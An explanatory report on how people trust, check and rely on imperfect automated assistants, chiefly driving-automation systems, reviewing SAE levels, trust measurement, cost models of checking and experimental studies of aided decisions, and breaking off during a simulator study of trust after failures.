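# Human reliance on automated driving assistants and co-pilots that can be wrong

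## Driver assistance, shared control, trust and reliance: the basic ideas

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches while the person behind the wheel remains responsible for the drive. These driving systems are automated assistants, which share a task with a person by acting, warning or advising. Other examples are autopilots, collision alarms, navigation aids and programs that answer questions. Research on reliance examines how people decide when to let an assistant act, when to check it and when to do the work themselves, given that it will sometimes be wrong.

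A driver on a highway switches on a system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed, slowing for traffic ahead. The system does this well for an hour. Then the car in front changes lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle, and the system does not brake. Whether the car crashes depends on whether the driver is looking and how soon they realise that the car is not slowing down. The weakness had not shown up earlier because the car had met no stationary vehicle, but it is well known. The *Pre-Drive Questionnaire*, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote for a study of driving automation, includes among its 34 true-or-false statements about such systems that the system "may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane". Drivers have died in crashes in which neither they nor the system braked.

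### What each level leaves to the driver

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual way to describe these systems, on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the problem of sharing a task.

A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, while a Level 2 feature (partial automation) does both. In a chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells drivers to "constantly supervise" both kinds of feature, and to steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. So in the highway example, the driver must see the stopped vehicle and brake, even if the system gives no sign of trouble. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives the rule of thumb that a person who is expected to pay attention is still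 driving.

A Level 3 feature (conditional automation) performs the whole driving task under limited conditions, and the driver must drive when the feature requests it. Until then, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the feature. The association adds that several companies have designed Level 3 features for congested highways only. An older leaflet, SAE International's *Automated driving*, defines a "request to intervene" as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A takeover is the driver's return to manual control, whether requested or not. If a Level 3 feature overlooks a stopped vehicle and issues no request, a driver who was reading the news was not required to be watching the road, whereas a Level 2 driver was responsible for catching the same error.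 Levels 4 and 5 never require the driver to take over.

Two details of the scheme cause confusion. First, the levels describe features, not cars, so one car may offer both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature, and the driver's duty depends on which is in use. Second, the 2021 standard excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, since they neither automate driving nor change the driver's role. A collision warning still affects what a driver does, and this report counts it as an assistant in the broad sense.

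Engineers also distinguish shared from traded control. Under shared control, the person and the assistant act on the same task at the same time. For example, a lane-keeping system and the driver may both apply force to the steering wheel, helping or hindering each other. Under traded control, they take turns, as when a driver hands the car to a Level 3 feature and later takes it back. Level 2 systems can involve both, because the driver may add some steering while the system steers and may end the system's turn by braking.

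### Trust, reliance, compliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for the human side comes from two reviews. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever remains. A driver who watches a film while a Level 2 system is on is misusing it, and switching off a sound braking system after one false alarm is disuse. Abuse deserves more attention than it usually gets. Calling something misuse blames the driver, but a design that gives a person an hour of watching with nothing to do is arguably abuse as well.

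In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See argued that trust plays a large part in both the misuse and disuse of automation. Their cases of misuse include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their cases of disuse include paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under this definition, a driver can trust a car to brake only if the driver has something to lose and cannot be certain that the car will brake.

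Earlier definitions differed on what kind of thing trust is. The most widely used one, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 for relations within organisations, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Other researchers equated trust with risky behaviour. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. They borrowed a sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. On the highway, the driver believes that the car brakes for traffic (belief), feels that it will keep the trip safe (attitude), plans to leave the braking to it (intention), and keeps a foot off the pedal (behaviour). In this sequence, trust is the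 attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the assistant's action or advice replace the driver's own. Reliance comes in degrees, since a driver may leave the steering to the car while holding a foot over the brake.

Research on warnings distinguishes compliance from reliance, terms that Lee and See take from Meyer's 2001 work. Compliance means acting when the assistant gives a warning, e.g., braking at a collision alarm. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means taking no action while the assistant indicates that all is well or stays silent. Compliance can lead a driver to brake unnecessarily at a false alarm, whereas reliance can lead a driver not to brake when the assistant misses a hazard.

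Calibration is the match between trust and what the assistant can do. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the assistant's capabilities, which may lead to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of them, which may lead to disuse. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to cars in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. They say that poorly calibrated trust leads people to use a system too little or to use it for things it was not built to do.

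Calibration alone is too coarse for the highway case, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). Suppose, for illustration, that of every 1,000 vehicles a system comes up behind, it responds correctly to the 999 that are moving but not to the one that is stationary. A driver who expects it to be right 99.9% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but has the same expectation in front of a stationary vehicle, where the system always fails. The driver's trust lacks specificity, which more hours of smooth lane-keeping will not provide.

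Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea of calibrated trust back to the 1980s and find that there is still no agreed definition of "appropriate trust", which writers often confuse with appropriate reliance. One early study defined calibration as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, i.e., the share of cases in which the system is right, while Lee and Moray in 1994 compared the system's capability with the user's trust. A driver can meet only one of these definitions, for instance by trusting a system too much but still braking in time out of habit.

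### Acting wrongly, signalling wrongly, saying something untrue

An assistant can fail the person who depends on it through its actions, its signals or its statements. In the highway example, it acts wrongly by not slowing down for the stopped vehicle. It can also act when it should not, e.g., by braking hard on an empty road.

A driving assistant can give a false warning or fail to warn of a real hazard. Missed warnings are harder to notice, because a driver who hears a false warning can look up and see that the road is clear, but nothing prompts the driver to check when a warning is missing.

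An assistant can also give the driver false information about the world or about its own abilities. A dashboard picture that shows an empty lane where a truck is standing is a false claim about the world. A message that the car will brake for any obstacle is a false claim about its abilities, and the driver may see it weeks before the first trip. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). An attentive driver can observe wrong actions in the assistant's performance, but a statement about how the system works or what it is for can raise trust before there is any performance to observe.

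One fault may produce all three failures at once. If the sensors miss the truck, the car does not brake, the alarm stays silent and the display shows a clear lane. A driver who checks the display for reassurance then sees a second error consistent with the first.

An assistant can give false information without lying, since a lie ordinarily requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and wants somebody else to believe it. Lee and See point out that automation lacks intentionality, although it embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may still attribute motives to it, especially when it speaks. Truthfulness is therefore best understood as a property of the output, meaning whether what the assistant signals or says is true. Whether anybody meant to mislead is a separate question about the people who wrote the message or sold the car, and the answer does not change the braking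 distance for the driver approaching the truck.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) identifies thirty measures in use and sorts them into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals.

The most common published questionnaire on trust in automation comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words related to trust and described trust and distrust in writing. This produced a list of 96 words, including "deception", "lie", "falsity" and "misleading". Then 120 participants rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated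 (−0.95 for trust in machines), and the researchers concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. In a further study, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used these judgments to group the words into clusters, from which they derived the questionnaire's twelve statements.

The US regulator's questionnaire reproduces all twelve items, each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first reads "The system is deceptive". Others concern underhanded behaviour, integrity, dependability and whether the person is wary of the system. The scale covers truthfulness in words that imply intent, but the overall score is usually an average of all twelve answers. A driver who had seen an empty lane on the display and a truck through the windscreen might reasonably rate the system as deceptive, or only as unreliable, and the overall score would not show which.

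The scale has known weaknesses. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) note that the scale's developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has since eased some of the doubt. In its study, 270 US participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Scores were much higher for the good version of the car (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations), and a statistical model that included the scores explained over 70% of the variation in people's intention to use each system. However, participants only read about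 the systems, so the study measured intentions rather than actual use. The answers also fell into two groups, roughly the negative statements and the positive ones. This fits poorly with the claim that trust and distrust form a single dimension, but it could equally be an effect of the wording.

Twelve questions are too many to answer in moving traffic, so researchers typically give the scale after a block of trials or at the end. During a drive, they often ask a single question, such as how much the person trusts the system now, or whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last prompt. The 2025 validation study offers a three-item version for this purpose. Home-made questions are easier still, and Kohn and colleagues found them to be the most common method, but they make results somewhat harder to compare across studies. The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*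 (2025) of the Jian scale warns that changing the wording of an established scale carries a similar risk.

Behavioural measures record whether people hand over a task, follow a warning, check the assistant's work or intervene, and how quickly they do so. In a car, these measures cover glances at the road, hands on the wheel, and the timing of braking or steering. Kohn and colleagues class gaze as physiological, but in a driving study it also serves as a record of checking. Researchers can collect these data without interrupting the driver, and the behaviour they record bears more directly on whether the car crashes. But they are harder to interpret as evidence of trust. Drivers may keep their hands on the wheel because they doubt the system, or because the car sounds an alert when they let go. They may look away from the road because they trust the car, or because a phone has lit up.

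A driver's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it because other factors affect the steps between attitude and behaviour. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on and confidence in one's own driving all affect the intention to rely on it, and lack of time can prevent the driver from acting on that intention. For example, a tired driver may leave the system on without trusting it much. Someone who does trust it may still switch it off because driving is more fun.

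What people say about automation does not always match how they use it. In one study that Lee and See review, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse the automated ones. In another, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in 1993, people who scored as prone to complacency about automation on a questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored as less prone detected 18.7%. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of what a particular driver will do when a stopped truck appears. Braking in time is also weak evidence that a driver distrusted the car, because the driver may have trusted it completely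 until a second before.

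## The choice between relying, checking and doing it oneself

A person who works with an assistant can let it act unchecked, check its work, or do the task alone. Each option has drawbacks, and a simple model that weighs them shows what someone who knew all the relevant numbers would choose. People rarely know these numbers, and in experiments they depart from the model in several ways, but the model is still useful for identifying what they would have to judge correctly.

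### The expected cost of checking

Suppose that an assistant is right in a share r of cases (its reliability) and that an error nobody notices costs C. Someone who never checks loses (1 − r)·C per case on average. A check costs c in time and effort, and catches an error with probability d. Someone who always checks pays c and still loses (1 − r)·(1 − d)·C to the errors that slip through. Comparing the two totals, checking pays only if

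c < (1 − r)·d·C

Let C = 1000 and c = 5, in the same unit, and let d = 0.9. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so checking is worthwhile. The average loss per case is 6 with checking (5 from the check and 1 from errors it misses) and 10 without. If the assistant is right 99.9% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9 and checking is no longer worthwhile. The average loss is then 5.1 with checking and 1 without. Checking stops being worthwhile when reliability rises above about 99.4%.

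A better assistant therefore makes checking look less worthwhile, although the loss from each error is still 1000. In 1,000 cases, the 99% assistant makes ten errors, and a person who checks catches nine of them. The 99.9% assistant makes one error, which a person who has stopped checking doesn't catch. One error gets through in both cases, so the better assistant saves the person the effort of checking but doesn't reduce the harm.

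In the model, this is still a good result because the average loss falls from 6 to 1. On the road, however, the driver benefits from the saved effort, while other people share the harm from a crash. A driver who counts only their own losses uses too small a C and will stop checking too early. This is one argument for requiring Level 2 drivers to supervise at all times, even when they think a glance isn't worth the effort.

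The reliability used in the model, r, should also be the one for the current situation rather than the average. The system in the earlier illustration fails only at stationary vehicles. At its average reliability of 99.9%, checking seems like wasted effort, but in front of a stationary vehicle r is zero and a check is worth up to 900. The driver has to look up to find out which situation they are in. The best they can do without looking constantly is to check when something hints at trouble, such as the car in front changing lanes, and even that requires some attention to the road.

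Checks can also be worth less than they seem. If d drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example with the 99% assistant, the expected benefit of a check only equals the effort it takes. A driver who looks up too late to brake gains nothing from the check. The formula assumes that checking never does harm, but a person who checks may override an assistant that was right. Suppose this happens in one of every 100 cases where the assistant was right, and each mistaken override also causes a loss of 1000. The expected loss is then 9.9 per case, more than the 9 that checking prevents when d is 0.9. So whether to check depends partly on how good the person is at the task.

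### One's own skill, and confidence in it

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse the choice between accepting an assistant's answer and working the problem out alone. Let P_AI be the assistant's chance of being right and P_H the person's. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving the problem costs effort λ. A person who wants the best expected result accepts the assistant's answer if

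P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the effort divided by the stakes. With stakes of 1000 and an effort of 20, the person should do the work only if their chance of success is more than two percentage points higher than the assistant's. If they have a smaller advantage, they should still defer, even though they are better at the task. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and attribute it to the incentives, because it would happen even if the person knew both probabilities exactly.

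Whether that description is fair depends on whether the person's effort counts. If only accuracy matters, as in a medical diagnosis, deferring to a less accurate assistant is a mistake. If effort matters too, deferring can be the right choice, and even according to the paper, workers may legitimately accept a small loss of accuracy when little is at stake. Effort matters less as the stakes rise, so it should hardly count where an error could kill someone. Drivers may still act as if it does, because the chance of an error on any particular stretch of road is too small to notice.

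People have to make this comparison using estimates of both probabilities. In 1992 Lee and Moray studied how operators responded to faults in an automated system, and proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on how operators' trust in the automatic controllers compares with their confidence in their own manual control. Trust roughly corresponds to P_AI, and self-confidence to P_H. A nervous new driver may therefore leave a mediocre lane-keeping system on because they trust themselves even less, and an experienced driver may switch off an excellent one. People can rely too much on an assistant because they underrate themselves, as well as because they overrate the assistant.

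Later studies support the comparison but suggest that people make it with some bias. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Kantowitz and colleagues found that people tended to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, particularly in familiar settings. De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between the two ratings strongly predicted whether the person or the automation got control, and that people had a basic bias towards their own abilities. Schwark and colleagues showed that the estimates shift easily. In a visual search task, participants used an aid more when the researchers labelled the task difficult, whatever its actual difficulty, but relied more on themselves when a "difficult" task also carried a higher reward. In the formula, higher stakes only make effort matter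 less, so they give no reason to prefer oneself to a more accurate assistant.

### When an aid is worse than none

Some aids leave people worse off than having no aid, which would not happen if people could ignore a bad aid with no downside. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one, and estimated the reliability below which aids stop helping. The result is often cited as a rule that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable is worse than none.

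In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) re-examined Wickens and Dixon's estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help its users. They did this for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool for air traffic controllers was accurate enough. Wickens and Dixon had scored 35 comparisons from −2 to 2, according to whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. This method treats a large effect in a small study as no effect if it isn't statistically significant. Rein and colleagues instead used the size of each effect, in 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which were in the original set. Their line crossed zero at 0.65, with a wider interval,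 from 0.39 to 0.72.

That interval is too wide to be much of a threshold. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much the aids helped. At 67% reliability, one study of visual search found a benefit of about three standard deviations, while at 60% a study of aircraft flight found harm of more than two. The one driving study in the set found that an aid with 71% reliability helped experienced drivers by about one standard deviation, and one with 96% reliability helped them by 1.7. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group, used very similar tasks, and measured how people performed on something other than their main job.

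This pattern suggests that a poor aid is most harmful when people are too busy to do without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, people often rely on flawed automation to save mental resources for other tasks. A driver on a phone call is less able to look at the evidence and discard bad advice than someone with nothing else to do.

Applying any such figure to a car is also difficult because reliability depends on what one counts. The air traffic tool, called Conflict Probe, predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. Its reliability was above the interval when the analysts gave it credit for a large set of aircraft pairs that it correctly left unflagged, and below it when they did not. The problem is more extreme for emergency braking, because a system that correctly does nothing on hundreds of kilometres of clear road will score close to 100% even if it fails to respond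 to half the stopped vehicles it meets.

Zhang and colleagues tested how an aid's reliability interacts with the difficulty of the task. In their first experiment, 36 university students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, in 400 trials without an aid, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time. A cartoon figure above the shape gave the aid's suggestion, and participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. With only two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than guessing and is best ignored. Judging by their accuracy, participants ignored it fairly well, but they answered more slowly than when working alone.

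The good aid helped only slightly. On difficult shapes it raised accuracy by about two percentage points over the bad aid and one point over no aid, and the second difference was within the margin of error. A comparison of the full distributions of response times with and without an aid showed no general gain in efficiency. Participants were much less accurate after the good aid's wrong suggestions than after its right ones, whereas the difference for the coin-toss aid was not significant. They evidently gave the good aid more weight, as they should under the model, and this reduced their accuracy when it was wrong.

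The experiment probably understates this harm, because the researchers excluded the four participants who would have looked most overreliant. These participants were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the good aid misled them, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not engaging with the task.

In a second experiment, with 36 other students, trials with the two aids and with no aid came in random order. The good aid again improved accuracy on difficult shapes. But once the analysis accounted for whether each suggestion was right, it no longer mattered which aid had made it. Participants seem to have judged each suggestion on its own, with little regard for the aid's track record. This is plausible when people switch between several aids at short intervals. Modern cars also have several aids, such as lane-departure warnings, collision warnings and speed-sign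 readers, and a driver who hears a chime may not recall how good that particular system has been.

### Following advice that is wrong

Shape judgments take about a second and require no reasoning. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people a slower and more realistic problem. Each of 72 psychology students steered a ship in an online simulation, trying to avoid another vessel in 40 scenarios. After 16 seconds an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the participant had eight seconds to choose. A turn was necessary in 32 scenarios, and the aid recommended the wrong direction in four of them. Participants knew the aid was reliable but imperfect, though not how reliable it was.

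Participants followed the aid's turn recommendations 72% of the time when it was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall, they followed the aid somewhat less often than it was right (87.5% of the time), so on average they underused it. They also had almost no ability to tell which recommendations to reject, which is the purpose of checking. A person who rejects advice at random loses good recommendations without being any more likely to reject bad ones. When the aid was right, participants who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who overrode it.

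After 40 scenarios, participants rated how far they had trusted the aid to give accurate advice. This rating had a correlation of 0.45 with how often they complied, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. The true relationship may be stronger, because a single question is a rough measure of trust, and noise in either measure weakens a correlation. But Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens with a similar result, in which people who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more, and changes in reliability affected trust over twice as strongly as they affected dependence.

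A second experiment, with 56 students, used a less accurate aid that recommended the wrong turn 8 times out of 32, mostly in the harder scenarios. This time participants followed correct recommendations more often than wrong ones (75% versus 57%). Trust and compliance were also more closely linked, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups, so trust accounted for between a third and a half of the variation in compliance.

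Compliance with the aid fell from 81% on easy scenarios to 73% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on it more when the problem was harder. Under the cost model, difficulty could raise or lower reliance, because it reduces both the aid's chance of being right and the person's own. Participants apparently responded to the drop in the aid's chances and neglected the drop in their own. The researchers suggest that the aid's mistakes were easy to notice, and that people were overconfident about handling hard problems themselves.

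Half of the participants in this experiment also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, with lower figures on harder scenarios. This made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. However, the figures were a weak guide to when the aid would fail. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, and on the hardest scenarios the aid displayed 65–69% but was wrong 41% of the time. An explanation given in advance seemed more useful. Ships in the simulation were supposed to turn right and pass behind the other vessel, and in an earlier version participants followed only 48% of correct advice to turn left. The figure rose to 61% after the researchers added this rule to the aid's calculations and told participants they had done so. The explanation may not have caused the increase, because the aid changed at the same time and the two figures come from separate studies.

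It is unclear how much a wrong recommendation mattered in this task. In the first experiment, ships passed at nearly the same distance whether the aid was right or wrong. In the second, participants who followed wrong advice passed at roughly 57 pixels, compared with 21 for those who rejected it. The aid's recommendations also took account of efficiency and the rules of navigation, so advice could be wrong overall without being dangerous. If an undetected error does little harm, following 68% of the errors is not a serious failure. The study is stronger evidence that people struggle to spot an assistant's errors than that they would accept the same risk with a truck ahead.

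### Deciding in advance and deciding case by case

The ship's aid made a recommendation and waited for a decision, but many assistants act without waiting, so the person has to decide beforehand whether to let them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in the same people. Its 23 participants were experienced quiz players who competed in 24 matches alongside 16 question-answering programs built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The programs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

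In one part of the game, the first player to press the buzzer answered, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and shut it out of the question. Programs could buzz too, and their human teammates had no chance to review the answer. The humans could only mute a program for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues call this choice delegation. In the other part, the humans agreed on an answer, then saw two programs' answers, explanations and confidence scores before deciding what to submit. The researchers call this adoption.

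Teams were good at deciding when to adopt a program's answer. Their own first answers were right 43% of the time and those of a randomly chosen program 59% of the time, but their final answers were right 82% of the time. Choosing a correct program every time there was one would have been right 78% of the time. Teams gave up a correct answer for a program's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt a program's correct answer in 3.9%.

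Teams had more trouble with delegation. Eight of the nine gained from muting, and these eight captured 79% of the points that perfect foresight would have brought. But teams muted at the best moment in only 9% of cases. They muted too late in 73%, often after the program had already lost them points, and too early in 18%. These figures rest on estimates, because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if a program had not buzzed first.

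The cost model helps explain the difference. Someone who delegates must decide based on the assistant's average reliability across everything it will meet before they can intervene again, while someone who sees the answer first can judge that particular answer, using their own knowledge and any sign that it is odd. For example, one program buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. A teammate who had seen the program's answer beforehand could have stopped it.

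Seeing the output first does not protect people when the signs are misleading. When a team and one program gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other program's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both programs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases. Confidence scores helped little, because one program's 90% did not mean the same as another's, and teams' decisions based on those scores were right only 52% of the time. The low error rates may not carry over to ordinary users, because the players were experts with time to confer and the question-writers had looked for weaknesses in the programs.

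Switching on a Level 2 system is mostly delegation. The car steers without waiting for approval, and by the time the driver can judge a steering movement, it is under way. Checking then means watching an action in progress and stopping it in time, which puts an upper limit on d however clever the driver is. If the car instead proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, that manoeuvre is a case of adoption. Such confirmation is possible only where a few seconds' delay does no harm, which rules it out for emergency braking.

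### Paying people to think for themselves

If people defer because solving a problem isn't worth the effort, paying them for the effort should make them defer less. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ to their model, paid only when the person solves a problem correctly alone. The bonus exactly offsets the temptation to defer when θ = λ/P_H, where λ is the effort of solving the problem and P_H is the person's chance of getting it right. If the person values that effort at one penny and succeeds half the time, the bonus should be two pence.

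They tested the idea on 180 people, who classified up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw a program's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to pick from 16 categories. One group earned 6p for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3p, plus 6p if they solved the image themselves, but only when the program had low confidence.

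The payments had a large effect on behaviour. Participants accepted the program's answer without attempting the image in 50.5% of cases under the ordinary scheme, 13.0% with the bonus on every image and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% under the ordinary scheme, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The paper reports both differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, differences of that size would normally be indistinguishable from chance, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers weighted their data.

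The overall change was small, but the changes within groups of images were larger. On images that humans usually classified better than the program, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, while the general bonus lowered it slightly. On images that the program classified better, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the general bonus and to 52.3% with the targeted one, which Holstein and colleagues count as underreliance.

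Participants still benefited from that good advice, however, as accuracy on these images rose under both schemes, from 81.4% to 84.1% and 87.1%. Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work by looking at the program's answer, choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the same answer. With the general bonus, 45% of responses fitted this pattern, against 17% under the ordinary scheme. Some of these people will have reached the same answer on their own, but others told the researchers that they did it for the money. The recorded drop in reliance is therefore partly due to people who chose to solve the image themselves but still copied the program's answer.

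Under the targeted bonus, participants reported a higher mental load than under the ordinary scheme and completed fewer images, averaging 23.6 compared with 25.4. The bonus also depended on the program having low confidence where it was likely to be wrong. A driving system may overlook a stopped truck without any drop in confidence, and the driver would then have no reason to make an extra effort when it was needed.

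## How trust changes with experience of success and failure

Drivers judge a driving assistant's reliability largely from what they have seen it do, because they can't look up how reliable it is in the situation ahead. Researchers describe this as a feedback loop in which the assistant's performance changes the driver's trust, and trust changes how much the driver relies on the assistant. That reliance also affects what the driver sees the assistant do, which can keep a wrong belief about its reliability in place.

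A driver who switches off lane-keeping after it drifts once will not see it succeed later, so nothing corrects their low opinion of it. A driver who trusts the system fully and looks at a phone misses the moment when the car drifts and recovers, and remembers the trip as another success. Someone who always brakes early for stationary traffic never finds out whether the car would have stopped. What drivers hear before their first trip sets their initial trust, and *The more you know* (2019) suggests calibrated trust as a benchmark for designing that information.

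### Counting, and a simpler rule

An ideal learner could estimate an assistant's reliability by counting how often it has been right. If it has been right in s of n cases, a standard estimate of its chance of being right next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This assumes that its reliability is constant and that, before any experience, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A single case changes the estimate less as the record grows. After 19 successes, a failure lowers the estimate from 20/21, or 0.95, to 20/22, or 0.91. After 99 successes, a failure lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

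A cruder rule uses only the current level of trust, T, which lies between 0 and 1, rather than a record of past outcomes. After a success, T becomes T + a(1 − T), so trust rises by a fraction a of its distance from 1. After a failure, T becomes T − bT, so trust falls by a fraction b of its current value. If b is larger than a, failures weigh more than successes.

Let a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, values chosen for illustration rather than measured. One failure takes trust from 0.80 to 0.48, and it takes about 19 successes to restore it. Over many cases, average trust settles where gains and losses balance:

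r·a·(1 − T) = (1 − r)·b·T

Here r is the assistant's reliability, as before. Trust stays near 0.70 for a system that is right 95% of the time, near 0.93 for one that is right 99% of the time, and near 0.33 for one that is right 80% of the time. If a and b were equal, average trust would equal r, so the asymmetry makes the driver underrate the system. This may be reasonable, because trust is an attitude as well as an estimate, and a driver may have good reason to be wary of a system whose rare errors can kill.

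The two rules also treat old failures differently. One keeps a failure in the count permanently, while under the asymmetric rule the failure's effect shrinks by 5% with every success. But even under the asymmetric rule, the 19 successes that bring trust back to 0.80 would have raised it to 0.92 without the failure. Whether trust has recovered therefore depends on whether it is compared with its earlier level or with the level it would otherwise have reached.

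### Published models of trust

Many published models have a similar form, in which the next value of trust is a multiple of the current one plus or minus something. A recent example comes from Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with a and b above, their equation is

T(k + 1) = αT(k) + βd(k) + γ

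Here k is the time in seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and mental workload follow equations of the same form. The model is "hybrid" because trust, perceived risk and workload change gradually, but reliance is either on or off. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, if perceived risk is below a personal threshold, or if workload is above a personal threshold.

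The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 16 people, who drove through a simulated city and rated their trust, risk and workload at red lights and stop signs. The automation never failed, though participants did not know this in advance. The model therefore describes how trust responds to a demanding road, and has no term for failures, which the asymmetric rule is mainly about. On average, trust fell slightly when the road was demanding. Estimates of α were close to 1, which means trust changed slowly.

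The model matched all three sets of ratings well for 9 of the 16 drivers. For 13 drivers, it also reproduced whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy, but the researchers had fitted it to these same data. They then took seven drivers whose data the model had fitted well, refitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them and around 40% or lower for two.

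A threshold matters because it can turn a temporary loss of trust into a lasting one. Suppose the driver in the worked example uses the system only while trust is above 0.6. One failure takes trust to 0.48, and the driver switches the system off. Six successes would bring trust back above the threshold, but the driver sees none while the system is off. The driver needs some other reason to switch it back on, such as a heavy workload. The hybrid model can't reproduce this lasting loss of trust, because trust in the model changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain made this assumption to keep the model simple and plan to relax it.

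### A car that swerves into the next lane

Researchers have to ask people about their trust often to see how failures change it from one minute to the next. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving completed three drives of about 15 minutes each on the same 33 kilometres of simulated motorway. The car had Level 3 automation, so they could watch YouTube on a tablet. Eight times per drive, they rated aloud how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

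The first drive was sunny and uneventful. For the second, the researchers added heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. They also told participants that half their pay depended on how well the drive went, though everyone received full pay. Average trust fell from 5.7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second. Manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

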